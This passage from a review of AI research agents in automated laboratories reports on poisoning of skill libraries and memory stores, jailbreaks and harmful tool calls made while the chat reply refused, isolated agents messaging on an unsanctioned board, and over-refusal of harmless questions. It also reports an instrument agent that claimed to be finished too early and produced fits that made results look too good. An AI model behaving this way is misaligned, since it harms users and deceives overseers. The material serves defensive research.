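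*EVOMAL* (2026) describes attacks that spread through coding agents' skill libraries. The attacker plants a skill that looks like an ordinary tool but contains hidden code. The agent can spread this code without running it, because it imitates the skill's structure when writing its own skills and copies the hostile part. The libraries ended up with 4.9 to 9.0 times as many malicious skills as the attacker had planted, and copies can keep multiplying after someone deletes the original. *SkillPoison* (2026) describes an attack in which the agent learns a bad procedure from its own task experiences, without the attacker planting a skill.

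Self-improvement can also go wrong without an attacker. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that merely accumulating memories can make an agent less safe. In one case, safety held steady and then collapsed at round 60, which suggests that a particular experience caused the change and that a short trial could have missed it. It also reports that agents exploited simple rules that their memories linked to past success. For example, the dye agent, pursuing its score as in the previous section, might learn that leaving out runs with a low liquid volume raises the average yield, save that rule to memory, and apply it in every later analysis.

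*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of several hundred papers, concludes that stored material can be harmless when an agent saves it but become unsafe when the agent reuses it more widely than the original conditions justify. For example, an agent may have been right to leave out low-volume runs on the day a pump was leaking, but wrong to keep leaving them out after the pump was fixed.

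### From one agent to several

Laboratories may divide work among several agents, with one searching, another analysing and a third reviewing. These agents exchange messages or share a data store, so text from an untrusted web page can reach an agent that never opened the page. By then another agent may have summarised the text, and a filter that inspects web pages won't check the summary.

The experiments on memory are also evidence about shared stores. Each session in *MemoryDojo* began with a fresh context and only the retrieved notes, which is roughly the position of a second agent reading the first one's notes. In four of the five memory systems, an instruction aimed at one type of task also took effect during other types, though less often. In the experiment by Dong, Xu and colleagues, the false record passed from one user's session to another's. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), a paper that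 presents its authors' own memory system, adds the case of an agent that behaves well until others trust it and then writes false entries. (A later section describes a test with a malicious partner in a research discussion.)

Agents may also communicate when their operators mean to keep them apart. METR reported that in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 joined the attack. No outsider had planted instructions on the board, so the incident shows that such a channel can form but doesn't show how well an outsider could exploit it.

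Repetition also makes a false claim look better supported. For example, the search agent might save the note about butanol, the analysis agent might cite the note in a summary, and the planning agent might cite the summary. The store would then hold three statements that butanol is poor, all from one uploaded file. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that several poisoned entries can make an instruction seem like an established requirement. In Letta, 21% of poisoned retrievals contained both the original entry and later copies under the simple attack, compared with 53% under the refined attack, which was also much more effective.

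### Three reviewers who miss the same error

Suppose three agents review each result, and each misses 20% of errors. If they miss errors independently, all three miss only

$$0.2^3 = 0.008,$$

or 0.8%. If they always miss the same ones, 20% get through, and the second and third reviewers add nothing.

Real reviewers are probably somewhere in between. Let $h$ be the share of errors that all three miss for a common reason, and $r$ each reviewer's independent chance of missing any other error. Each reviewer's total must still be 20%, so

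$$h + (1-h)\,r = 0.2, \qquad P(\text{all three miss}) = h + (1-h)\,r^3.$$

| Errors missed for a common reason | Errors that get past all three |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 10.1% |
| 20% | 20% |

A fourth or fifth reviewer hardly changes the middle rows, because extra reviewers reduce only the independent part.

Copies of one model have the same training, so they may have the same blind spots. Using different models helps with some faults, as it did with the false datasets in the work of Gyevnár and colleagues. It may help less against hidden instructions, because instructions that beat the most resistant model in the 2026 competition often worked on the others too.

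Reviewers can also fail together because they have the same input. If all three read only the search agent's summary, which omits the uploader's name, none of them sees the name, even if they use different models. The chemist could give one reviewer the original files instead of the summary.

A laboratory can measure how often its reviewers miss the same errors by planting known ones. If three reviewers each miss 20 of 100 planted errors independently, about one error should get past all three. If ten do, the reviewers together provide much less checking than the laboratory thought.

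### Labels, expiry dates and rollback

The most direct defence is to label each note with its source. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a strict version in which the software marked outside text as untrusted and included an instruction not to form memories from it. The share of false preferences and beliefs that the model saved fell from 99.8% to 4.6% for GPT-5.5, but only from 99.4% to 69.6% for GPT-5.4 and from 96.2% to 78.8% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Another defence, a set of automatically refined instructions, cut the rate to 6.2% or less for all six models tested. When the attacker adapted to it, the rate for Kimi K2.6 rose to 64.6%.

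A rule against forming memories from outside text would be too strict for research even if every model obeyed it, because the agent would remember nothing of the literature. Chen, Feng and colleagues distinguish permission to store something from the authority to influence a later action. Under this approach, the dye agent could save a note from an unknown dataset and use it to suggest an experiment, but not to rule one out. The chemist would have to run extra experiments as a result. The label also has to stay with the note whenever it is merged with others or summarized, and a correctly labeled note can still be false.

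An expiry date limits how long a bad note can affect an agent. *MemSecBench* gives the example of a payment instruction that is valid until 30 June. The agent saves the account details without the date and sends money to an obsolete account in July. A solvent's price or an instrument's calibration also goes out of date, but a melting point does not, so an agent whose notes all expire after a month will have to repeat sound work. Bad notes do not reliably fade by themselves. In *MemoryDojo*'s longer runs, their effect weakened over time in four memory systems, but in Letta they still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later.

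Rollback restores the store to an earlier state. If the chemist discovers in session 40 that a note from session 3 was false, a full rollback discards 37 sessions of notes, most of them probably sound. Removing only the bad material is difficult. When *MemSecBench* tested agents on this task, they removed or neutralised the false content in 86.3% of cases, but managed this without losing any required good memory in only 56.1%.

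Deleting a faulty note doesn't remove the summaries, skills, plans and other material the agent derived from it. Chen, Feng and colleagues found little evidence on repairing this derived material, and *Always-On Agents* reports that neither EvoScientist nor DeepScientist has been shown to carry a retraction through to later findings. Recording which earlier notes each new note relied on would help, but it would take more storage and slow the agent down whenever it saves a note.

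The dye agent's measurements from sessions 4 to 40 would still be valid, since the false note affected which reactions it ran, not the instrument's readings. But the memory store would contain no butanol yields, and once the note was deleted, nothing there would explain why, so the chemist would have to reopen the question of butanol manually.

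## Whether safety training for conversation carries over to actions

In most of the failures described so far, the user meant well and someone or something else was the cause. But a user can also ask an agent for something harmful, or make a reasonable request that becomes dangerous as the agent works through it. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, mostly using examples of conversation. A model that refuses to describe a harmful act may still carry it out when it has the tools.

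### Three permitted steps

Refusal training uses pairs of requests and replies to make a model more likely to decline harmful requests and help with harmless ones. The harm an agent causes may not be visible in any such pair.

Suppose the dye chemist asks an agent to clean a reaction vessel. The agent closes the outlet valve to keep the rinse water in, heats the vessel to loosen the residue, and disables the pressure-relief device because that needs cleaning too. The laboratory permits each step, but together they leave hot water in a sealed vessel with no pressure relief. At 120 °C, the trapped air and steam would reach about 3.3 times atmospheric pressure.

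Let $v$, $h$ and $r$ equal 1 if the valve is closed, the vessel is hot and the relief device is disabled, and 0 otherwise. The danger is

$$D = v \, h \, r,$$

which is 1 in only one of the eight possible combinations. A monitor that inspects one call at a time sees only one of the three. It could prevent the accident by never allowing heating, but then the laboratory couldn't run most of its reactions. The steps might also be hours apart, at the request of three different people. A chemist cleaning the vessel by hand could make the same mistake, but might notice the relief device lying on the bench.

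*SEAM* (2026) runs a similar test on agents that operate a computer through its screen. The hazard is apparent only when the agent combines what it has seen on different screens. Qwen3.8-Max took the harmful action in 91.6% of cases in one configuration and 47.3% in another. Adding one sentence describing the hazard to the user's instruction lowered the rate to between 1.1% and 22.0% for every general-purpose model. So the models mostly avoided the harm once it was described in the request, which is where refusal training has taught them to detect it.

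### Requests that a model refuses in conversation

The AgentHarm benchmark, released in 2024, tests agents on openly harmful tasks and scores which tools they call, with what inputs, in what order and to what effect. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) ran a small model on the benchmark's 176 public test requests and counted harmful actions even if the agent refused later, since an agent can do part of a job before refusing the rest. Scenarios that had weakened the model's refusals in conversation also raised the share of runs with an unsafe action from 30.7% to 40.3%. This suggests that the same training affects both replies and actions, but it doesn't show how much of the protection carries over to tool use.

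Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, compared models' text responses with their tool calls. All six models they tested sometimes refused a harmful request in text while carrying it out through tool calls. A person reading only the text would think the model had behaved well. With extra safety instructions, 219 such cases remained.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, adapted this design for five open models. They wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, health care, education and law, each in a chat version and two versions with tools, one of which added pressure to comply. The tools could change a student's grade or start a bank transfer, for example. A program checked each proposed call against 20 rules, such as whether it skipped a required authorisation. Their main measure is

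$$\Delta = \frac{\text{requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools}}{\text{requests refused in chat}}.$$

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe calls with tools, all requests | Unsafe calls with tools, requests refused in chat ($\Delta$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 17.2% | 13.2% |
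| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 11.2% | 9.8% |

(These figures are for the version without added pressure.)

The table implies that Qwen made an unsafe call on about 52% of the requests it had refused in chat and 62% of those it had not, so its refusals in chat were a poor guide to its actions. For Llama, the figures are about 23% and 48%, so its refusals carried over to its actions more often. Adding safety instructions reduced $\Delta$ from 63% to 39% for Qwen and from 25% to 3% for Gemma.

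Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. For each model, they averaged its internal activity just before it replied to harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and took the direction of the difference:

$$\hat r = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}.$$

Earlier research had linked this direction to refusal in chat. Giving the models tools reduced activity along it in four of the five, and lower activity predicted unsafe tool calls in all five. But restoring the activity to its chat level eliminated only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four of the models. It eliminated 90% in Gemma, almost always because the model stopped calling tools altogether. The activity seems to influence whether a model acts more than how safely it acts.

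### Differences other than the tools

In these tests the chat prompts never mentioned tools, while the other prompts named particular tools to use. The wording therefore changed along with the tools, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. Comparisons between studies are weaker still, because the tasks differ and the judges measure different things. For example, one judge may read a reply for dangerous information, while another may be a program that checks a tool call for a missing authorisation.

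A weak agent can also look safe because it fails to act. Command R made a tool call on only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also called tools on only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. *SEAM* controls for this by pairing each harmful task with a harmless twin. Three models that rarely took the harmful action completed only 24.2% to 65.5% of the harmless twins, while others completed more than 90%.

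*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another solution: starting each model partway through a prewritten job, just before an unsafe tool call, so that it can't avoid the decision by failing at an earlier step. Beam's developers report that Beam rarely went ahead with the harmful action. This suggests that an agent can stay cautious when it acts, although the developers were testing their own model and left out weapons of mass destruction and offensive hacking.

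### The same models inside chemistry agents

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) ran the closest comparison for science in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* They gave 50 requests for ways to make a chemical more harmful to four GPT models, first on their own and then inside each of five scientific agents: CACTUS, ChemToolAgent, STELLA, Biomni and DrugAgent. They tested each request in its plain form, in two reworded forms, and with PAIR, an automated jailbreak that revises the request in response to the model's replies. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of three attempts produced a harmful answer.

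GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 2% of plain requests both on its own and in STELLA, but to 20% in ChemToolAgent, 24% in Biomni and 72% in DrugAgent. The newest model, GPT-6-Luna, gave harmful answers to at most 4% in any agent.

The most striking result is for PAIR, which succeeded on 2% of requests against GPT-5.5 alone and on up to 60% once the model was inside an agent. The 2% is oddly low, since one of the simple rewordings succeeded on 26% against the model alone, so PAIR seems to have been a poor attack in that setting. A fairer comparison uses the most successful of the four approaches in each case.

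| Model | Plain requests, bare model | Plain requests, five agents | Best of four approaches, bare model | Best of four approaches, five agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 2–72% | 56% | 36–76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4% | 4–50% | 26% | 52–60% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 10% | 8–28% | 36% | 36–66% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 4% | 2–4% | 16% | 18–30% |

On this measure, the agent was less safe than the model alone in 18 of the 20 combinations. Some of the gaps are tiny (one request accounts for two percentage points), and the researchers did not repeat the PAIR runs. But the rise for GPT-5.5 is at least 26 points in every agent, which is hard to attribute to chance.

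The tools don't seem to be the main cause. With GPT-5.5, switching off STELLA's external tools lowered PAIR's success rate only from 54% to 52%, and switching off Biomni's tools raised it from 56% to 60%. Lee and colleagues don't know which other part of the software is responsible, but it could be the standing instructions, the extra context or the repeated calls to the model. A laboratory can change any of these without thinking of it as a safety decision.

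GPT-5.5 judged the answers and no chemist checked them, so some of the "harmful" answers may have been wrong. DrugAgent, which produced the largest increase, also cut GPT-5.2's score on difficult science questions from 62% to 28%.

### When tools make an agent safer

GPT-5.2 was safer inside CACTUS than on its own. The PAIR attack's success rate fell from 56% to 36%, and the model explicitly refused 40% of the requests, up from 10%. One of the simple rewordings also worked 6 to 14 percentage points less often in CACTUS for all four GPT models. The experiment doesn't show why these attacks were less successful there.

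Tools will probably prevent some harm. A model without tools that has wrongly learned that two solvents are compatible will repeat the mistake, while an agent can look up their safety data, much as Coscientist looked up the procedure for ibuprofen. In the cleaning example, an agent that can read the state of the valve and the relief device might detect the danger, whereas a model without tools would depend on the chemist to mention both.

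Access to hazard data helps when the risk comes from ignorance, but it helps less when the user is malicious and may want the data to cause harm. It also helps only if the agent consults the data. None of the comparisons above tests a model on the same tasks with and without a source of hazard data, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### SafeScientist and its simulated laboratory

In *SafeScientist*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a research agent with several safety checks and a benchmark, SciSafetyBench, to test it. The benchmark has 240 risky research tasks, ten for each combination of six scientific fields and four kinds of risk. The four kinds are requests from openly malicious users, requests that disguise a harmful aim, well-meant requests that overlook a bad consequence, and work that is dangerous to carry out.

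Another 120 tasks involve 30 simulated laboratory tools. Each tool is a function with settings, such as a reactor's temperature, and comes with a list of hazardous settings or combinations. Language models wrote most of this material, and human experts reviewed it.

Zhu and colleagues attacked the agent in three ways. They disguised harmful requests, for example by translating them. They also added a malicious participant to the discussion in which several agents develop a research idea, and they added an instructor who urged the agent to operate equipment unsafely.

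| Defence | What the researchers measured | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request monitor | Risky requests rejected, plain and disguised | 30.1% (GPT-4o alone) | 78.7% |
| Tool monitor, honest instructions | Tool calls that followed the safety rules | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Tool monitor, malicious instructor | Tool calls that followed the safety rules | 5.8% | 47.5% |
| Ethics reviewer | Ethics score of the finished paper | Draft's score | 44.4% higher |

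The tool monitor undid most of the damage from the malicious instructor. It helped much less when the instructions were honest, and half the tool calls still broke a safety rule. Refusal training can do little about these violations, because nobody asked for anything harmful and the agent chose the bad settings itself. The ethics reviewer acts last, so it can improve the paper but can't undo an experiment.

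A separate test on 20 biology tasks gave the agent a safety score of 4.83 out of 5 with one version of the request monitor and 3.30 without any. But a refused task automatically scored 5, and the agent refused 90% of them. The remaining two tasks must have averaged

$$\frac{4.83 - 0.9 \times 5}{0.1} = 3.3,$$

the same as without the monitor. All of the improvement came from refusing. That may be the right response to 20 risky tasks, but the test included no ordinary ones, so an agent that refused everything would have scored a perfect 5.

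### Judging the whole sequence

Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SciTrace*, added two things to SafeScientist. One is a running record of warnings, so that a concern raised while the agent is choosing an idea still counts when it plans the experiment. The other is a check on each tool call that also considers all the calls before it. A language model answers three questions, and the software combines them into a score:

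$$s = 0.4\,(\text{harmful request}) + 0.4\,(\text{dangerous combination}) + r.$$

The first two terms are 0 or 1, and $r$ is 0, 0.1 or 0.2 depending on how unsafe the call is on its own. The call goes ahead if the score is below 0.4. From 0.4 to 0.5 the system proposes a safer version, and above 0.5 it blocks the call. If the model detected the danger in the cleaning example, the third step would score 0.4 and the system would propose a safer version. But a call that is plainly unsafe on its own, such as heating a vessel past its limit, would score only 0.2 and go ahead if the request was innocent and the model detected no dangerous combination.

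To test the check, Swaminathan and colleagues collected cases in which SafeScientist's monitor had approved every call but GPT-4o judged the whole sequence unsafe. They found 80, averaging 3.5 calls each. SciTrace flagged 63 of them (78.8%). SafeScientist's call-by-call monitor missed all 80 by definition, but the paper doesn't report how many dangerous sequences it did stop, so the overall share it misses is unknown.

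Some of the 80 may be due more to a weak monitor than to harmless steps. In one chemistry case, the second call named a target that leads to a chemical weapon precursor controlled by treaty. A monitor that compared targets with a list of controlled substances might have stopped the agent there without considering the other calls. The vessel is a clearer example of harmless steps, since no list of forbidden steps would include closing a valve.

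With Qwen2.5-72B, SciTrace also rejected 65.2% of a malicious partner's attempts to steer a research discussion towards something dangerous, compared with 39.1% for SafeScientist. Swaminathan and colleagues attribute the difference to SciTrace's running record, because SafeScientist judges each message separately, which lets an attacker advance in small steps. SciTrace's checks made each run take 37% to 44% longer.

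The scores depend heavily on the set-up. Zhu and colleagues found that SafeScientist with GPT-4o made safe tool calls in about half of cases, but Swaminathan and colleagues measured 81.2% when they ran SafeScientist with the same model. GPT-4o also scored the results, and in an informal check its scores matched people's less closely on physics and materials science than on biology and chemistry. The tools are simulated, so the results don't show what would have happened with real equipment.

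### Agents that refuse less of everything

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, compared chat models with deep-research agents, which search the web and write a report. They used 2,400 hazardous questions from 12 disciplines and 600 harmless ones that contain the same alarming words but ask about things like detection or emergency response. The harm score for a reply is

$$S = H \cdot R \cdot \frac{E + N}{8},$$

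where $H$ is the severity of the question from 1 to 5, and $R$ is 0 if the model refused and 1 if it answered. $E$ measures from 1 to 4 how workable the answer is, and $N$ how much it adds to what is publicly available.

The agents averaged 1.504, which is 32.3% higher than the chat models' average of 1.137. But the two groups contain different models. A more informative comparison is between one model on its own and the same model in WebThinker and DeerFlow, the two open agent frameworks that Li and colleagues tested.

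| System | Hazardous questions refused | Harmless questions refused | Harm score, all hazardous questions | Harm score, answered ones only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 53.7% | 54.7% | 1.331 | 2.895 |
| in WebThinker | 12.1% | 0.0% | 2.520 | 2.869 |
| in DeerFlow | 25.8% | 0.0% | 1.625 | 2.191 |
| o3-mini alone | 73.2% | 34.7% | 0.723 | 2.694 |
| in WebThinker | 41.7% | 0.0% | 1.391 | 2.384 |
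| in DeerFlow | 34.2% | 0.0% | 1.561 | 2.372 |
| Qwen3.5-35B alone | 64.9% | 16.8% | 0.976 | 2.798 |
| in WebThinker | 59.2% | 13.3% | 1.124 | 2.769 |
| in DeerFlow | 52.5% | 88.3% | 0.662 | 1.427 |

The harm score rose in five of the six combinations, each time because the agent refused less often. The answers it gave were no more harmful on average, although this may be partly because it also answered milder questions that the bare model would have refused.

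The agents usually refused fewer harmless questions as well. Without a framework, DeepSeek-R1 refused harmless questions about as often as hazardous ones, so its refusals were almost unrelated to danger. Inside either framework it refused only hazardous questions, which shows better judgment in that sense, but in WebThinker it also answered 88% of them. The one combination with a lower harm score, Qwen in DeerFlow, refused 88.3% of the harmless questions, which would make it nearly useless to a researcher.

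Google's deep-research agent refused slightly more hazardous questions than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its answers scored higher (3.010, compared with 2.329). Li and colleagues suggest that the agent's searches supplied hazardous details the model didn't have. If so, searching made the answers more hazardous, the opposite of the benefit from looking up safety data.

As in the other science benchmarks, language models wrote SciHazard's questions and scored the answers, though the scores agreed fairly well with those of human experts. SciHazard also measures written answers, and someone with a workable answer must still carry out the experiment. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, a position paper, argues that debates about biological risk often confuse giving information with the ability to carry out the work. According to the paper, current agents plan well but still struggle with hands-on laboratory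 skills and troubleshooting. Some of today's safety may therefore come from agents' lack of skill, and that part will shrink as they improve.

### The cost of refusing legitimate research

A model can refuse often and still be poor at judging which questions are hazardous. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 74.8% of the harmless questions and 54.5% of the hazardous ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, refused 8.8% and 61.2%. Haiku would be much more likely than Sonnet to help a chemist who asks how to neutralise a toxic by-product, and slightly less likely to help someone who wants to produce it.

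The chance of a wrongful refusal also grows with the length of a task, as the chance of meeting a hostile document grows with the length of a search. If a monitor wrongly stops 1% of harmless calls, independently of one another, it will interrupt about 63% of tasks that take 100 harmless calls. A model with the same error rate that only answers questions would wrongly refuse 1% of harmless questions. A laboratory whose agent stops during most overnight runs will be tempted to switch the monitor off.

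Checking whole sequences of actions can cause more false alarms, because legitimate research on dangerous things involves the same steps as misuse. In one of Swaminathan and colleagues' biology cases, an agent studying antibiotic resistance to help design new treatments looked up a bacterium's genome, searched a public database of resistance genes and requested a structure prediction for one protein. SciTrace flagged the combination and switched the structure prediction to a harmless laboratory strain. Swaminathan and colleagues count this as a success, but a medical researcher might reasonably call it a false alarm, since patients are infected with the original bacterium.

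The vessel is easier to handle because its danger doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. A rule could forbid heating only while the valve is closed and the relief device is disabled, which would block one of the eight combinations and allow the other seven. But no rule about the vessel's state could distinguish the medical researcher from someone with worse motives who made the same three calls.

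## Commands to laboratory instruments and the limits of checking them first

A rule against heating a sealed vessel works only if the software can determine whether the vessel is sealed. The command to heat is the same valid line of code whether the valve is open or closed. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety design for self-driving laboratories, calls this mismatch between valid commands and safe ones the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap".

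When an agent sends the command itself, something other than the chemist has to check the vessel first.

### What physical action adds

Some physical actions cannot be undone. A chemist can restore a deleted file from a backup, but cannot separate two solutions that a robot has mixed or recover a sample that a measurement has used up.

Whether a command is safe also depends on the state of the instrument. An atomic force microscope maps a surface by moving a very fine tip across it. Moving the tip sideways is harmless while it is raised, but can break the tip or scratch the sample if the tip is pressed into the surface.

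In *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) had language-model agents operate an atomic force microscope. They tested their system, AILA, on 100 tasks ranging from planning an experiment to analysing the results. The models struggled with basic tasks and with coordinating several steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did unexpectedly badly, even though it answers questions about materials well. Small changes to the prompt caused large changes in GPT-4o's results. The agents also sometimes departed from their instructions, which the researchers consider a safety concern.

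Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the study is a poor guide to how often current agents would fail. But the consequences of departing from instructions have not changed, and a user still can't ignore an unrequested movement of the instrument's tip the way they could ignore an unrequested sentence.

### The trapped-ion system at Duke

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, describe a check that runs on real equipment. Their laboratory at Duke University holds ions (charged atoms and molecules) in an electric trap and manipulates them with lasers. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 writes programs for ARTIQ, the software that controls the lasers and electronics. A separate program, the filter, sits between the agent and ARTIQ and is the agent's only connection to the apparatus.

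1. The agent submits a tool call that contains its complete program.
2. The filter searches the program for forbidden constructs, such as commands to the computer's operating system.
3. The filter runs the program in a simulation, where software models replace the instruments. This produces a list of every hardware operation the program would perform.
4. The filter compares each frequency, amplitude, voltage and pulse with limits that the operator has set for that device.
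5. If everything is within the limits, the filter issues a token that authorises this exact call, once.

The token permits one exact action, so the agent can't get approval for a weak laser pulse and then send a strong one. The token resembles the capability that Hardy proposed after the Tymshare incident, except that Hardy's capability permits access to a file.

The agent needs a token from a person to take any action that could cause irreversible damage. It also needs one to turn off the field that holds the ions, because this releases all of them and the laboratory has to reload the trap. A token can allow an action to be repeated a set number of times.

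The filter does not use a language model to make its decisions. Misleading text in an error message might therefore change the program that the agent writes, but not the limits that the filter applies to that program.

With the filter in place, the agent wrote and ran five stages of calibration, from cooling the ions to measuring how long a quantum state lasts. The operator gave advice during only one stage, on data quality and how to shorten a cooling sequence, which went from roughly 80 milliseconds to 19. In a separate test, the filter approved all 631 realistic calibration programs, so it doesn't seem to interfere with ordinary work. When Wang and colleagues attacked the filter, it enforced its intended limits, but some forbidden code got past its screening.

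(The filter also remembers programs that have passed, so the agent can resubmit an identical one without another simulation. If the operator later tightens a limit, someone has to cancel the old approvals by hand.)

### One path out of a thousand

Whenever a program reads an instrument, the simulation has to supply a value. The simulated photon counter in the Duke system always reports zero, so if a program does one thing when it detects light and another when it doesn't, the simulation runs only the second case.

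Suppose the dye agent writes a program that starts at 60 °C, measures the yield ten times, and raises the temperature by 5 °C after every reading above 70%. In a simulation whose sensor always reads zero, the flask stays at 60 °C and the program passes. With the true yields from the earlier example, which peak at 80%, the real flask would reach 95 °C, 20 degrees above the safe limit of 75 °C.

Each reading has two possible outcomes, so a program with $n$ such readings has

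$$2^n$$

possible paths. Ten readings give 1,024 paths, and twenty give more than a million. In the dye program, 848 of the 1,024 paths contain at least four increases and so go past 75 °C. The simulation followed one of the other 176.

The problem is worse if the program repeats a step until the yield passes some value. The number of paths then has no fixed limit, and inspecting the code cannot in general guarantee that the loop will stop.

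Wang and colleagues exclude such programs with a filter that rejects a program if it detects that a later operation depends on a measurement. They acknowledge that the filter may miss the same logic in a less direct form. Their calibrations avoid the problem because all the operations in each program are set before the first measurement.

The agent can still adapt between programs by reading the results, writing a new program and submitting it for checking. If the dye agent similarly submitted each temperature as a separate command, the filter would need at most ten checks instead of 1,024, because it would check only the path the agent took. The filter would block the fourth increase, to 80 °C.

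This solution adds a pause between commands, which hardly matters for a reaction that takes hours. But the quantum state in the Duke calibration lasted less than a thousandth of a second, so an experiment that has to respond while the state survives cannot wait for a new program. The filter cannot automatically approve such experiments.

### Hardware that the simulation does not contain

A simulation can only show operations on devices it models. The Duke agent also used a waveform generator outside ARTIQ to cancel magnetic noise from the power lines. The simulation did not model the generator, so calls to it needed a token from a person.

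The laboratory keeps its most hazardous equipment away from the agent in two ways. The valve that lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber appears in the simulation, but the filter rejects any program that operates it. The oven that supplies atoms to the trap runs on a separate power supply and doesn't appear in the simulation. The agent cannot send commands to the oven, which is a simple application of the principle of least privilege.

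The paper is less clear about a device that the simulation includes but the operator forgot to list. It describes the filter as blocking calls to such a device and referring them to a person, but its later summary of the filter's limits states that undeclared devices pass. A laboratory that wanted to use the software would have to check which is true of its own version.

Even if every device is listed, a combination of individually permitted settings can be dangerous. If two channels feed the same laser beam and each has a limit of 10 milliwatts, both can pass the filter while the beam carries 20. The filter can enforce a limit on the total, but only if the operator thinks to write one. The filter also checks only the settings that each program commands, and relies on earlier reviews for any settings left over from a previous run. The sealed vessel presents the same problem, since an earlier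 program might have legitimately closed the valve.

The models of the devices can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues say their simulation does not yet reproduce every advanced feature of the equipment, so its results can differ from what the hardware does.

### Within every limit and still pointless

An agent could heat an empty flask to 70 °C for six hours without breaking any limit. Similarly, the Duke filter checks voltages and pulses but not how the light affects the ions, so a program can satisfy every limit and still measure nothing of interest.

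Wang and colleagues' work on the magnetic noise gives some reason to doubt their expectation that the agent will notice such errors from its own results. The agent repeatedly announced that it had finished when it had only exhausted one approach. It also fitted a smooth decay to a signal that collapsed and then revived, and the operator had to point out errors in the fits that would have made the results look too good.

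With the operator's help, the agent extended the useful lifetime of the quantum state from about 0.18 to about 1.5 milliseconds. Synchronising each measurement with the power line gave the same lifetime, which supports the claim that the agent's waveform cancelled the noise.

When the researchers later gave the same model the individual problems in a fresh session, it solved them. They suggest that the long record of earlier attempts kept the agent pursuing the same approach, though they caution that the evidence comes from one campaign. They are building a second agent that receives the goal but not the history, which might help. A second agent would not make the filter better at recognising a senseless experiment, however, and a biased sensor could mislead both agents.

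### Limits that apply during the run

Checking a program beforehand is hard when nobody knows which path it will take. *Safe-SDL* proposes that software also monitor the apparatus during the run and adjust each command to the apparatus's current state, using a method from control theory called a *control barrier function*.

For the dye flask, let $T$ be the temperature and let

$$h(T) = 75 - T,$$

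which is the margin left before the limit. The controller requires the margin to shrink no faster than in proportion to its size:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad \frac{dT}{dt} \le \gamma\,(75 - T).$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$ per minute, the rule lets the flask warm by at most 1 °C a minute at 65 °C, but by only 0.1 °C a minute at 74 °C. If the agent requests 3 °C a minute at 65 °C, the controller lowers the rate to 1 °C a minute, the smallest change that satisfies the rule. The calculation uses only the current temperature, so it protects all 1,024 paths equally.

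The guarantee holds only if the thermometer is right and the controller has a reasonable model of how the flask heats up and is able to change the temperature fast enough. Suppose the reaction warms the flask by 2 °C a minute and the cooling system can cool it by only 1 °C a minute. At 74 °C, no setting of the heater or the cooler meets the rule, and the flask goes past the limit. The controller would have had to prevent the reaction from reaching that point, which it can do only if somebody has put the necessary chemical knowledge into the model.

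*Safe-SDL* combines this with a procedure borrowed from databases. The software receives a request, reserves the equipment and records its state, simulates the operation, tests it against the limits, carries it out and confirms the result. Reserving the equipment would help with the vessel because nobody else could close the valve between the check and the heating.

If a step fails, a database can return to its earlier state. *Safe-SDL* includes a similar rollback, but restoring the software's records does not restore the reagents. A later design by several of the same researchers, Zhang and colleagues, addresses this more directly by marking operations that cannot be reversed, so that the software can require a higher level of approval for them or block automatic repeats. Repeats are dangerous because if a robot adds acid and the confirmation gets lost, a second attempt doubles the dose.

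*Safe-SDL* supports its design mainly with theory and an analysis of existing systems. By October 2026, Zhang and colleagues had built a control program that could communicate with devices and record commands, but they had not built the safety gate that would monitor experiments as they run.

### A protocol for approving instrument commands

*LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026; not the group that built SafeScientist) proposes the Lab Agent Protocol, a common standard for communication between agents and instruments. Each instrument would publish a signed description of what it can do, its physical limits and how dangerous each operation is.

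| Class | Operations | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | Emergency stop and abort | Always allowed |
| S1 | Routine and reversible | None needed |
| S2 | Costly, hard to reverse, or using up an irreplaceable sample | A person's token or a standing permission |
| S3 | Hazardous, such as lasers, high pressure or radiation | A token from a safety authority, and a report that the interlocks are in order |

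As at Duke, a token covers one exact action. It contains a digital fingerprint of the instrument, the operation and every setting, so changing the temperature by one degree makes it invalid. It also works only once.

The fingerprint covers the settings but not the state of the apparatus. A token to heat the vessel to 120 °C would look the same before and after someone disabled the relief device, and only the instrument's own checks could detect the change. Zhu and colleagues recognise that steps which are safe individually can be dangerous together. They assign this problem to a coordinator program with access to the whole sequence, which would, for example, check whether a sample is sensitive to air before sending it to an instrument that is open to the room. The simplest version of the protocol, with one agent and one instrument, has no coordinator and therefore lacks this check.

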